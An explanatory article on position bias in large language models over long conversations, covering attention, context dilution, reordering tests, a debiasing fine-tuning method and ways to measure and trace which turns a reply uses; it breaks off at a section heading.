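# Position bias in large language models over long dialogue histories

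## How a language model reads a conversation

Position bias is the tendency of a large language model to use the same information more or less depending on where it appears in the input. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. Many of them rely more on the beginning and end of that text than on the middle. As a result, a reply in a long conversation can miss something the user said earlier or be so general that it would fit many other conversations.

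A homeowner might use a chat assistant to plan a bathroom renovation. In turn 9 (a turn is one message, by the user or by the assistant), the homeowner mentions that the walls are old lime plaster and need a paint that lets moisture escape. The next fifty or so turns are about other things, such as tiles and an extractor fan. In turn 61 the homeowner asks which paint to buy, and the assistant recommends two coats of moisture-resistant acrylic. The reply is fluent and would look right to anyone who saw only the last question, because acrylic is a decent choice for most bathrooms. On these walls, however, it seals in the damp.

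Position bias is only one of several different faults that could produce this reply. Telling them apart starts with knowing what the model receives and what it computes from that input.

### One long row of tokens

A language model receives a conversation as a single row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software called a chat template converts the conversation into this row. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a typical template, which starts from a list of messages. Each message has a role, which is "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, or "assistant" for the model. For each message, the template writes an opening marker that names the role, then the text, then a closing marker. After the last user message, it adds an opening marker for the assistant with no text after it. The model continues the row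 from there until it produces a closing marker, and any further exchange extends the same row.

The details of the format vary by developer. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a format with one dedicated separator token, where ChatML, an early format from OpenAI, has two. In both formats, only the markers and the order of the tokens show who wrote a message and how long ago.

A language model retains nothing from one turn to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the application sends the earlier messages again along with the new one. A developer can pass a reference to the previous response instead of the text, but OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input. The assistant that wrote turn 62 could therefore use the words of turn 9 only if they were in its input.

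The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a single request can hold, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other recent models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* puts 200,000 tokens at about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. The bathroom conversation, at perhaps 160 tokens a turn, would take up one percent of a million-token window.

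Running out of room is therefore an unlikely explanation here. It is a real possibility in much longer chats, because the dialogue history the model receives can differ from what the user sees on the screen. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first. On paid Claude plans with code execution switched on, the system summarises earlier messages as the conversation nears the limit. The limit can also depend on the product. Claude Opus 4.8 has a limit of a million tokens through the developer interface and 500,000 in the chat application. If a summary left out the lime plaster, the error did not come from how the model used its input.

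### Queries, keys and values

Models such as Claude, Llama and GPT-4 are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. In the attention step, a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes the information that would be useful for updating this token's vector, the key describes the information the token can supply to others, and the value is the content it passes on.

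To find out how much token *i* should take from token *j*, the layer compares the query of the one with the key of the other:

eᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and the division keeps the scores in a range where training works well. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(eᵢₘ)

The output for token *i* is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

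yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Vaswani and colleagues write this computation for the whole sequence as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The weights are positive and add up to one, so whatever weight one token gains, the others lose. A layer runs many such computations in parallel, called attention heads (the 2017 model had eight per layer). Each head has its own matrices, and different heads come to pick out different relations. In the bathroom conversation, some head would ideally match the last token's query with the key of "lime" in turn 9, so that the plaster influences the choice of the next word.

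Chat models also apply a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set the score eᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever *j* comes after *i*, which makes the weight exactly zero. The mask suits a model that generates text from left to right, but it makes positions unequal. In a sequence of 10,000 tokens, all 10,000 can draw on the first, about half can draw on one in the middle, and only the last can draw on the last. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* reports a theoretical analysis in which this asymmetry by itself biases a model towards the beginning of its input. The mask also prevents the question in turn 61 from affecting the vectors for "lime plaster" in turn 9, so the model can connect the two only at tokens from turn 61 onwards.

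A residual connection adds the output of each step to the vector that went in, so the result of an attention step is x + Attention(x), with some rescaling. A token's own content therefore reaches later layers even when attention adds nothing useful. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that in deep models the vector can grow with every addition, which makes an early layer's contribution a shrinking fraction of a late layer's input.

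None of these formulas includes a token's position, so in the first layer, the last token's attention would be the same for any order of the tokens before it. Transformers therefore usually have a position encoding. The 2017 model added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector before the first layer. According to *CoPE* (2026), the dominant choice now is rotary position encoding (RoPE).

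Rotary encoding groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair, like a clock hand, by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer compares a query with a key, only the difference between their rotations matters, so for a given query and key, the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. The pairs rotate at different speeds. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard setting, in which the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest takes about 60,000. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens and slow pairs track position over long distances, which is why developers who want a longer context window change the constant that sets the speeds, as *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) explains.

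Rotary encoding is often described as weakening attention with distance, which is true only under special conditions, so this effect may not explain what happened to turn 9. Barbero and colleagues found the decay when every query and key was the same constant vector. With random vectors, the expected score was zero at every distance. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention peak at that distance. In Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, they found heads that use this property to attend to the immediately preceding token. Distance can therefore strongly affect attention, but how it does so depends on what the model has learned.

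### What length does by itself

Because attention weights sum to 1, a longer history can reduce the weight on a relevant token regardless of its position. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Its weight is then e⁵ / (e⁵ + N), where N is the number of other tokens and e⁵ is about 148. Among 100 other tokens, it gets 148/248, or about 60% of the attention. Among 10,000, roughly the length of the bathroom conversation, it gets about 1.5%.

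| Other tokens | Share with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a 60% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 14.2 |

The lead a token needs grows with the logarithm of N, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives in general form. A lead of 5 is realistic. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two Gemma models and measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each head, which averaged 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. They also proved that in any transformer with softmax attention and a finite vocabulary, every token's weight approaches zero as the input grows.

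A few very sharp heads may stay focused at lengths where the average head does not. The widest spread in the smaller Gemma model was 14.78, which by the table could still secure 60% of the attention among a million tokens. Dilution also need not change a layer's output. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that if the irrelevant tokens pass on values close to zero, the relevant one still dominates the sum, and the rescaling that follows restores its size. However, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces failures to find the right documents at the scale of a million tokens to this dilution. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that a substitute for softmax that can assign weights of exactly zero keeps its focus without an ever larger lead.

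This dilution is an effect of length. The relevant token's position does not appear in e⁵ / (e⁵ + N), so a model that suffered only from dilution would do worse in long conversations, but equally badly wherever the fact was. Anthropic's documentation also describes an effect of length, "context rot", in which accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows. In a live conversation, length and position change together, because every new turn adds competing tokens and moves turn 9 further from the end. Separating their effects requires an artificial set-up in which the length stays fixed and only the fact moves.

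### A definition by reordering

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, turn that set-up into a definition. An input consists of a question *q* and K segments s₁, …, s_K, for instance documents, that hold what the model needs for the answer. A permutation π puts the segments in some order, which gives the input x_π. Let *f* be the model, y* the correct answer and M a score such as exact match. A model without position bias satisfies, for any two orders π and π′,

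Σ M(f(x_π), y*) ≈ Σ M(f(x_π′), y*)

with both sums running over the same set of questions. Every segment is still there in every order, so the length is the same and dilution cannot explain a difference. To put a number on the bias, Li and colleagues take the accuracy in the best of the orders they tested minus the accuracy in the worst. This is the position gap. In practice they do not try every order. They move the one document with the answer through five places among twenty.

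The definition compares totals, so a model could get different questions right in different orders and still pass. The gap is a maximum minus a minimum, so it can never be negative, and chance alone will usually produce some gap. This gap tends to be larger in a small test than in a large one.

Position bias can be shown by plotting accuracy against the position of the evidence, which is the document or turn that holds the information the model needs. Primacy is stronger use of information at the beginning, and recency is stronger use of information at the end. When both are present, accuracy is high at the two ends and lower in the middle, so the curve is U-shaped. Nelson Liu and colleagues named this pattern "lost in the middle". The two ends need not be equally high. In the experiments that MIT News describes, models did best when the answer was at the beginning, and accuracy recovered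 only a little towards the end. The shape also varies with the task. Li and colleagues found a U for most models when the segments were documents, but when the segments were the options of a multiple-choice question, accuracy was generally highest at the first position, with no matching rise at the end.

### Order that ought to count

Reordering the turns in a conversation usually changes what they mean, whereas reordering documents from a search engine does not. Suppose the homeowner had written in turn 41 that a builder had looked at the wall and it was modern plasterboard after all. Acrylic would then have been a good answer, and a model that gave turns 9 and 41 equal weight would have been making a mistake. Order matters even more clearly for a message such as "I'd rather have the second one", which only makes sense in relation to the turn before it.

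Some model developers explicitly give later turns precedence. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises a version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, in which a later instruction overrides an earlier one if both have the same authority and are equally explicit. Authority takes priority over order, and the developer's instructions, which often appear in the system message at the start of the input, outrank the user's. A model that follows an instruction from the start over a request in the latest turn may therefore be behaving correctly, even though this would look like primacy on a plot.

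A model therefore shouldn't aim to use every turn of a dialogue equally. The reordering test still works, but only for reorderings that don't change the correct answer. Swapping turn 9 with the correction in turn 41 changes which paint is right, so a model that gives the same answer for both orders is wrong in one of them. In the original conversation, which had no correction, the homeowner could have mentioned the lime plaster before the tiles or after the towel rail without changing which paint was right. If the model's recommendation depends on when the plaster is mentioned, the model has a position bias.

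## Tracing a generic or off-topic reply to the turns it ignored

The paint recommendation in the bathroom conversation is a generic reply that would suit almost anyone who asked the same question. Neural chatbots gave replies like this well before they could process long histories. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on millions of lines of film dialogue. Its top answer to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know." Four stock phrases made up 32% of its replies, although "I don't know" appeared in only 0.45% of the training sentences.

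They put this down partly to how the network chose a reply. Given a message S, it looked for the reply T with the highest log p(T|S). A specific answer to the question about age has to share its probability with every other age, whereas "I don't know" fits nearly any question. Li, Galley and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for replies that are likely whatever the message:

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

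Here λ sets the size of the penalty. This formula and a related one produced more varied replies, and human judges preferred the related one to the original on Twitter conversations. In the Twitter experiment the network received only the message and the turn before it, and without the penalty it still wrote lines such as "I have no idea what you're talking about". A generic reply alone is therefore not a sign of position bias.

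Longer histories raised a different question, which was whether the models used them at all. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, trained models on intact conversations and then damaged the history at test time. They shuffled or reversed the turns, dropped the first or the last, kept only the most recent, scrambled the words inside every turn, or deleted all the nouns or all the verbs. For each kind of damage they measured the change in the perplexity of the human reply. Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

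perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(rₜ))

The sum runs over the *n* tokens of the reply. A perplexity of 12 means the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1 in 12, so lower perplexity is better.

Most changes to the dialogue history had little effect. On a collection of everyday chats, a small transformer had a perplexity of 28.7 with the history intact. Scrambling the words in every turn added 0.15, reversing the order of the turns added 1.25, and removing everything but the last turn added 3.28. An older type of network gave the same reply, "How much is it?", to a scene in a clothes shop and to a version with every turn scrambled. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) reached a similar conclusion through experiments on the models' internal vectors, which it found held little usable information about the history.

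A small change in perplexity, though, could mean either that the model fails to use the information or that the reply doesn't need it. A polite answer to "How was your weekend?" hardly depends on the greeting before it. In one of the datasets, where two players work out which friend they have in common, keeping only the last turn raised the transformer's perplexity from 10.6 to over 30, so the model did use earlier turns when the task required them. The evidence of recency bias is ambiguous in the same way. On the everyday chats, dropping the last turn raised the transformer's perplexity by 2.43 and dropping the first raised it by 0.27, but the last turn usually does matter more to a reply.

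Telling the two explanations apart requires deciding which turns a reply depends on. Feng, Qu and Haffari (2023), in *Less is More*, had eight annotators mark these turns in 160 conversations. Half came from ESConv, a collection of emotional-support chats, and half from Multi-Session Chat (MSC), in which two people talk over several sessions. In the annotated set, CGDIALOG, the turn just before the reply was one of its direct causes in about 90% of cases, and 81% of replies had only one or two causes in total.

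Feng and colleagues then removed turns from the input of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook. On ESConv, removing the causes, the turns people had relied on, raised perplexity only from 12.16 to 12.35, while removing everything else raised it to 22.65. However, there were more irrelevant turns than causes. When they removed equal numbers, perplexity without the irrelevant turns was 13.13, and when they blanked the turns out instead of deleting them, the order reversed (12.10 for irrelevant turns, 12.81 for causes). The wording of BlenderBot's own replies did change more when irrelevant turns were removed. In every version, the causes made very little difference to how well BlenderBot predicted the human reply.

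### How to score a reply

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a reply that somebody else wrote. Scoring the model's own reply is harder, and each of the usual measures can miss the fault in the bathroom conversation.

The oldest measures count the words that a reply shares with a human-written reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates what share of the reply's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, combines the shares for different lengths, and penalises replies that are too short. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the reference is "Use two coats of breathable limewash", the wrong reply "Use two coats of moisture-resistant acrylic" shares four of its six words with the reference, while the correct reply "Limewash would suit those walls best"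 shares one.

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, compared automatic scores such as BLEU with human ratings. For Twitter conversations, the version of BLEU that counts single words and pairs correlated at 0.39 with the ratings, but this fell to 0.13 once they removed punctuation and common words. For technical support chats, no measure correlated significantly with the ratings. Ratings from two halves of the group of human raters correlated at about 0.95, so the weak results were due to the measures rather than disagreement among the raters.

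Distinct-n measures the variety in a model's replies. Li, Galley and colleagues defined it as the number of different words (distinct-1) or word pairs (distinct-2) in all the replies, divided by the total number of words. Suppose a model answers three people with "That sounds great", "That sounds great" and "That sounds hard". These replies contain nine words in total and four different words, so distinct-1 is 4/9, or 0.44. They contain three different pairs, so distinct-2 is 3/9, or 0.33. The replies "Use lime paint", "Open a window" and "Tiles come first" would score 1.0 and 0.67.

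Those scores would stay exactly the same if the three people each got someone else's reply. Distinct-n can thus detect a model that repeats itself, but it can't detect a reply that has nothing to do with the conversation. It also falls as replies get longer, as *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) showed on several datasets, because words inevitably recur. The corrected version divides the number of different words N by the number that random drawing would give. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) states this expected number as

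E[N] = V [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

for C words from a vocabulary of V. With a vocabulary of 1,000, random drawing gives about 95 different words in 100 and 632 in 1,000. Plain distinct-1 would drop from 0.95 to 0.63, while the corrected score would be 1 in both cases.

Human ratings are the most direct measure of whether a reply fits what the user said, but they are slow and costly, so many researchers now ask a language model to do the rating. Early model judges did poorly. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023), the best of seven models detected 62% of randomly substituted replies, and ChatGPT detected 39%. Results for newer judges vary. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) found very close agreement with people, but in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reached correlations of only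 0.34 for the speaker's intention and 0.35 for style, on 50 examples.

In a long conversation, a judge can also overlook turn 9 and find the reply about acrylic relevant, whether the judge is a person skimming the transcript or a model with the same position bias as the assistant. Showing the judge turn 9 next to the reply avoids this, but only if someone already knows that turn 9 matters.

### The treatment effect of a turn

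*Position Debiasing Fine-Tuning for Causal Perception in Long-Term Dialogue* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to connect generic replies in long conversations with position bias. Its method, CPD (Causal Perception long-term Dialogue framework), aims to automatically find the turns that matter and train models to use them.

Their example is a conversation from ESConv. A user tells the assistant about a dispute with some friends, who responded badly to the user's personal problems and want more money than the user can give. They then discuss setting boundaries and keeping a journal. Later, the user asks, "What kind of people do I dispute with?"

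Qwen-14B-chat, an open model from Alibaba, replied generically that "everyone has different opinions and values" and described toxic relationships in general. After CPD training, the same model addressed the user's specific situation, a dispute with friends who had been unresponsive to the user's problems and had asked for too much money. It also gave some advice about setting boundaries.

The example is best taken as an illustration. Fan and colleagues also print a reply from an untrained Llama2-7B-chat, a small open model from Meta, and its last three sentences match the Qwen reply's word for word. Two models are very unlikely to have written them independently, so at least one of the printed replies is probably a mistake.

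To measure how much a reply depends on a turn uᵢ, they replace the turn with filler such as "hello" or "thank you", of about the same length, and leave the rest of the dialogue D alone. The treatment effect is

TE(uᵢ) = f(D) − f(D \ uᵢ)

where f is the perplexity of the correct reply and D \ uᵢ is the dialogue with the filler in place. Keeping the length similar matters because, as the previous section explained, length has an effect of its own.

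Suppose the correct reply has a perplexity of 12 with the turn and 18 without it. Removing the turn lowers the average probability per token from 1 in 12 to 1 in 18. Over a reply of 20 tokens, this makes the whole reply 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times less likely. The turn clearly matters, yet the formula gives 12 − 18 = −6. Dividing by f(D), as Fan and colleagues do to compare different dialogues, gives −0.5.

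The printed formula therefore gives relevant turns negative values, although the paper's text says they should have higher treatment effects than irrelevant ones. The rest of the method follows the formula, since a later step selects the turns with the lowest values as relevant. It is easier to reverse the sign and say that losing the turn raised perplexity by 6, or by 50%.

The same test works on the bathroom conversation if someone writes down a correct reply, such as "Use a breathable mineral paint", and can read the probabilities the model gives to the reply's tokens. If the reply's perplexity is 18 with the message about lime plaster in turn 9 and still 18 with filler in its place, the message had no influence on the model's chance of giving that reply. If the probabilities aren't available, one can generate several replies with and without the message and compare them.

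That result locates the failure but doesn't explain it. The model may have missed the message because of its position, or it may not know that lime plaster needs a special paint. Repeating the test with the message just before the final question helps separate these explanations. If the treatment effect is large there and close to zero at turn 9, with the same words and the same total length, the position of the message made the difference. A small effect is evidence of a failure only if the reply needed that turn, and many turns aren't needed. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models that received a shortened history of real conversations often did about as well as models that received all of it.

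### What Llama 2 did with distant turns

Fan and colleagues used the annotations in CGDIALOG to compare the treatment effects of relevant and irrelevant turns at each distance from the reply. For Llama2-7B-chat on the ESConv conversations, the effects of replacing relevant and irrelevant turns differed only within the last one or two turns. Further back, they were about the same. Changes to the last few turns also had a larger effect than changes to earlier ones, whether or not the turns were relevant. Training the model on similar conversations made it more sensitive to relevant turns, but it still distinguished them poorly from irrelevant ones in longer histories. Qwen-14B-chat behaved similarly.

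This fits what a user would see if a model had a strong recency bias. Unlike the reordering test, however, this comparison did not move any turns. The turns near the reply and far from it are different messages, and a distant turn that annotators marked as relevant may have contributed less to the reply. The sample is also small. The ESConv test set has 211 replies, and the turn just before the reply was relevant in more than 80% of cases, which leaves roughly 40 or fewer irrelevant turns at that distance.

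Fan and colleagues next removed the position encodings from Llama. This eliminated the model's preference for particular positions, but also its ability to distinguish relevant turns from irrelevant ones. That is unsurprising, because the model was trained with these encodings and without them can hardly distinguish "the friends owe me money" from "I owe the friends money".

Their solution was to keep position information inside each message and drop it between messages. If tokens *t* and *s* belong to the same turn, the attention between them is computed as usual, with position encoding. If they belong to different turns, the layer uses attention without position encoding, rescaled so that the two kinds have the same average size:

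A(t,s) = A_pos(t,s) within a turn
A(t,s) = A_nopos(t,s) × mean(A_pos) / mean(A_nopos) between turns

The model can then read the word order of "my walls are old lime plaster", but it can no longer determine from the encoding whether that message came two turns ago or fifty.

They fine-tune the modified model (train it further on a particular kind of data), then calculate the treatment effect of every turn in a dialogue and sort the values into two groups with k-means. This standard algorithm assigns each value to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. One centre starts at the lowest value and the other at the median. The group that started from the lowest value contains the relevant turns.

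| Llama2-7B-chat | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52% | 44% |
| Fine-tuned | 60% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned, position encoding only within turns | 88.6% | 79% |

Precision is the share of the selected turns that annotators had also marked, and recall is the share of the marked turns that the method found. Fan and colleagues emphasise the precision of 88.6%, but a rule that always chose the turn before the reply would have done just as well, since that turn is relevant about 90% of the time. Recall is more informative because such a rule would miss every relevant turn further back. The rise in recall from 48% to 79% suggests that the method finds many of these distant turns. It is also the study's cleanest evidence about position, because the models in the last two rows were both fine-tuned and differ in how they handle position.

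The procedure tests one turn at a time, so it could fail when several turns matter jointly. Fan and colleagues checked this on dialogues with more than five relevant turns. Replacing a relevant turn made the correct reply less likely no matter how many others they had already replaced, while replacing an irrelevant turn did not. CGDIALOG must contain few such dialogues, since most of its replies have one or two causes.

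### Training on relevant and irrelevant turns

The extraction step turns two large collections of conversations into training data in which every turn carries a label, relevant or irrelevant. MSC has 13,005 dialogues with an average of 53 turns, and ESConv has 1,300 with an average of 30. CPD then fine-tunes a model with a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible, made of three parts:

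L = L_pred + α L_IRM + β L_MTE

The first term is the usual negative log-likelihood, −Σ log p(rₜ | D), which gets smaller as the model gives the human reply a higher probability. The factors α and β scale the other two terms to a similar size.

Those two parts use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical. In both cases the model predicts the reply twice, once from the original dialogue and once from a copy in which a message from some other conversation replaces one turn:

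L_IRM = Σ KL( p(r | D) ‖ p(r | D \ uᵢ) ), for an irrelevant turn uᵢ
L_MTE = −Σ KL( p(r | D) ‖ p(r | D \ uᵢ) ), for a relevant turn uᵢ

In the bathroom conversation, L_IRM (invariant risk minimisation) would penalise the model if replacing a message about the towel rail changed its prediction about paint. L_MTE (maximising treatment effect) would reward the model if replacing the message about lime plaster changed that prediction. Training holds the prediction from the original dialogue fixed and adjusts only the one from the altered dialogue.

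L_MTE rewards any change, including a change to nonsense. Without the lime plaster, acrylic would be the right recommendation, but the loss rewards a shift towards acrylic no more than an equally large shift towards wallpaper. KL divergence has no upper bound, so the formula doesn't limit the size of the change it rewards either. The other two parts of the loss have to keep the replies sensible.

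CPD uses a sampling rule to choose which turns to replace and how often. Let q be how often a turn at a given distance from the reply is relevant. CPD replaces irrelevant turns with probability q, so most of those it replaces are near the end, where a model would otherwise learn that every turn is important. It chooses among the relevant turns with probability proportional to 1/q, which favours the distant ones. The number of rounds per dialogue is the number of relevant turns divided by the sum of their q values, rounded down.

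Suppose a reply has two relevant turns, the one just before it with q = 0.9 and a distant one with q = 0.05. Their weights are 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 and 1/0.05 = 20, so the distant turn is chosen about 95% of the time. The number of rounds is 2/(0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 2.1, rounded down to two. If only the distant turn were relevant, the number would be 1/0.05 = 20. The rare conversations that depend on something said long ago therefore get much more of the training.

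### How the retrained models did

Fan and colleagues compared CPD with the original models, with ordinary fine-tuning and with four other methods. RSM repeatedly summarises the conversation and gives the model the summary. CONSTRAIN, the method of Feng and colleagues, gives it only the last turn and one earlier turn that a separate classifier selects. RPP shuffles the turns at random during training, so that position no longer predicts relevance. ZOE trains the model on its own original replies as well as on the human ones. These are the results for Llama2-7B-chat, with human ratings of relevance from 0 to 2:

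| Method | BLEU-1, MSC | Distinct-2, MSC | Relevance, MSC | Relevance, ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.091 | 0.305 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.104 | 0.329 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Summaries (RSM) | 0.113 | 0.315 | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Selected turns (CONSTRAIN) | 0.117 | 0.141 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Random reordering (RPP) | 0.093 | 0.365 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Own replies (ZOE) | 0.108 | 0.342 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
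| CPD | 0.125 | 0.423 | 1.77 | 1.79 |

CPD came first on every measure except fluency, where all the methods were nearly equal. With Qwen-14B-chat, its relevance score was 1.82 on MSC and 1.84 on ESConv, compared with 1.73 and 1.74 for the next best.

Random reordering did badly. With Llama it produced less relevant replies than no training at all, even though it breaks the link between position and relevance more directly than any other method. This is probably because shuffling puts corrections before the statements they correct and answers before their questions. It did make the replies more varied, so here too distinct-2 rose while relevance fell. CONSTRAIN's replies were fairly relevant but had very little variety. It answered the question about the dispute with "You disputed with your friends."

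The human ratings deserve some caution because the paper reports no margins of error for the averages. Three annotators rated 100 dialogues of more than 20 turns each and agreed reasonably well (Fleiss' kappa was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). If the scores for individual replies typically lie half a point from the average, each average has a standard error of 0.05. CPD's lead of 0.27 over the original Llama on MSC would then be well beyond chance, while its lead of 0.09 over CONSTRAIN could, on its own, be luck. But CPD led in all four combinations of model and dataset, so luck is less likely to be the full explanation.

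The relevance score is also oddly defined. A reply got 2 points if it fitted both the user's personality and the conversation, and 1 point if it fitted only one. For MSC, the models never received descriptions of the speakers' personalities and could only infer those personalities from the text. The score therefore mixes the use of earlier turns with a more general impression of fit.

### Did less position bias cause the improvement?

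Fan and colleagues conclude that CPD alleviates position bias, which they call the root cause of irrelevant replies. Their results support a weaker claim, that CPD makes replies more relevant. L_IRM and L_MTE directly reward the model for depending on relevant turns and not on irrelevant ones, at every distance. This training would also help a model that had no position bias but was poor at identifying relevant turns.

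The sampling rule is the part of the training that specifically addresses position, so removing it is the paper's most informative test. Without it, BLEU-1 for Llama on MSC fell from 0.125 to 0.107, close to the 0.104 of ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen on MSC it fell from 0.146 to 0.118, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. On ESConv, Llama kept about 30% of its gain and Qwen kept half. Extra training on distant turns seems to account for a good part of the improvement. But the rule also sets how many rounds of replacement each dialogue gets, so removing it may change the amount of training as well as its distribution. For this comparison the paper reports only word overlap and variety, with no human ratings, and word overlap is a weak guide to relevance.

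A direct test would place the same relevant message at different distances from the question and compare the models' performance before and after CPD training. If training reduced position bias, the performance gap between distances would shrink. Fan and colleagues don't report such a test. They have fairly good evidence that position encoding between turns makes it harder for Llama to identify relevant turns, but only indirect evidence that the better replies come from a smaller position bias.

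The models are also old. Llama2-7B-chat has a context window of about 4,000 tokens, less than half the length of the bathroom conversation, and developers have since changed both the training and the size of their models a great deal. Nobody appears to have published a replication or direct successor of CPD by December 2026, so it is unclear how a 2026 model would do on these tests. Recent work on MSC tends to change the input rather than the model. *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) compares ways of storing and retrieving earlier messages for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *G-Long* (2026) builds a graph of past conversations. Both still report BLEU and ROUGE-L, now alongside ratings from a language model.

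### When a later turn repeats an earlier one

In long conversations, replacing one turn at a time can fail to detect that the model used a fact if another turn repeats it. Suppose the assistant had written in turn 30, "Since your walls need to breathe, choose a strong extractor fan." Turns 9 and 30 would then both contain the fact about the walls. Replacing turn 9 with filler might change nothing, because the model could still draw on turn 30, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model did not use the fact.

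*ContextCite* (2024) removes sentences from the input to see which ones a reply depends on. It has the same limitation, because if several sentences contain the same information, the reply changes only when all of them are removed. It also misses a source when the reply depends on it through an intermediate statement, or when the model already knew the fact from training. When estimating a treatment effect, the practical remedy is to search the history for repetitions and replace them together. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) focuses on the assistant's earlier turns, changing them one at a time before replaying the conversation.

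*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces such chains backwards. It starts from a phrase in the reply, scores the earlier turns, for instance by how much attention the phrase's tokens gave them, and selects the three highest-scoring turns. If the user or the developer wrote a selected turn, the search stops there. If the assistant wrote it, the method repeats the search from that turn, up to eight steps back. If the turn is the output of a tool, such as a booking system, the method goes to the turn in which the assistant called the tool. Finally, it discards the weaker links.

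In one conversation, an airline's assistant promises a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. A single search from this promise leads to the turn just before it, which confirms a cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The repeated search leads to the assistant's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, and from there to the customer's statement about being ill and the booking record that lists the insurance.

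Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,970 phrases from 685 conversations. A single search found between 11% and 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and set-up, and the repeated search found 82% to 94%. The tracing model does not have to be the one that wrote the reply, so the method also works on transcripts from closed systems. When a different model does the tracing, the results show where the information in a reply could have come from, not necessarily what the original model used.

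These numbers apply to ordinary chats only to a limited extent. The conversations all involve tools, and their long chains nearly always include tool calls. The models that did the tracing were small. Language models also wrote the reference answers, although people reviewed a sample.

A more basic limit in the bathroom conversation is that tracing starts from something the reply contains, while the problem with this reply is what it leaves out. Tokengeist could trace "acrylic" back to, say, a remark in turn 40 about wipeable surfaces, which would show what steered the recommendation, but it could not trace the missing lime plaster because no phrase in the reply refers to it. To trace that omission, someone has to supply the reply the assistant should have given and measure how much turn 9 contributes to that reply's probability.

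## Measuring how accuracy depends on position in one long prompt

Moving the plaster message from turn 9 to just before the final question shows whether position mattered in one conversation. Measuring a model's position bias in general requires testing several positions with hundreds of questions. Most researchers have done this with single prompts full of documents, because reordering the documents usually doesn't change the correct answer.

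For each question, the researcher collects one document that contains the answer and, say, nineteen distractors that don't. The researcher puts the answer document first and scores the model's reply, then repeats the test with that document in fifth place, tenth place and so on. The question, the wording and the order of the distractors stay the same. After a few hundred questions, the researcher plots accuracy against the position of the answer document.

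Two extra runs make the curve easier to interpret. In the closed-book run, the model gets the question and no documents. Many test questions are about facts that a model learned in training, and it will get those right wherever the document containing the answer is. In the oracle run, the model gets the question and only that document, which shows how well it does when it has nothing to search through.

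### The original experiment

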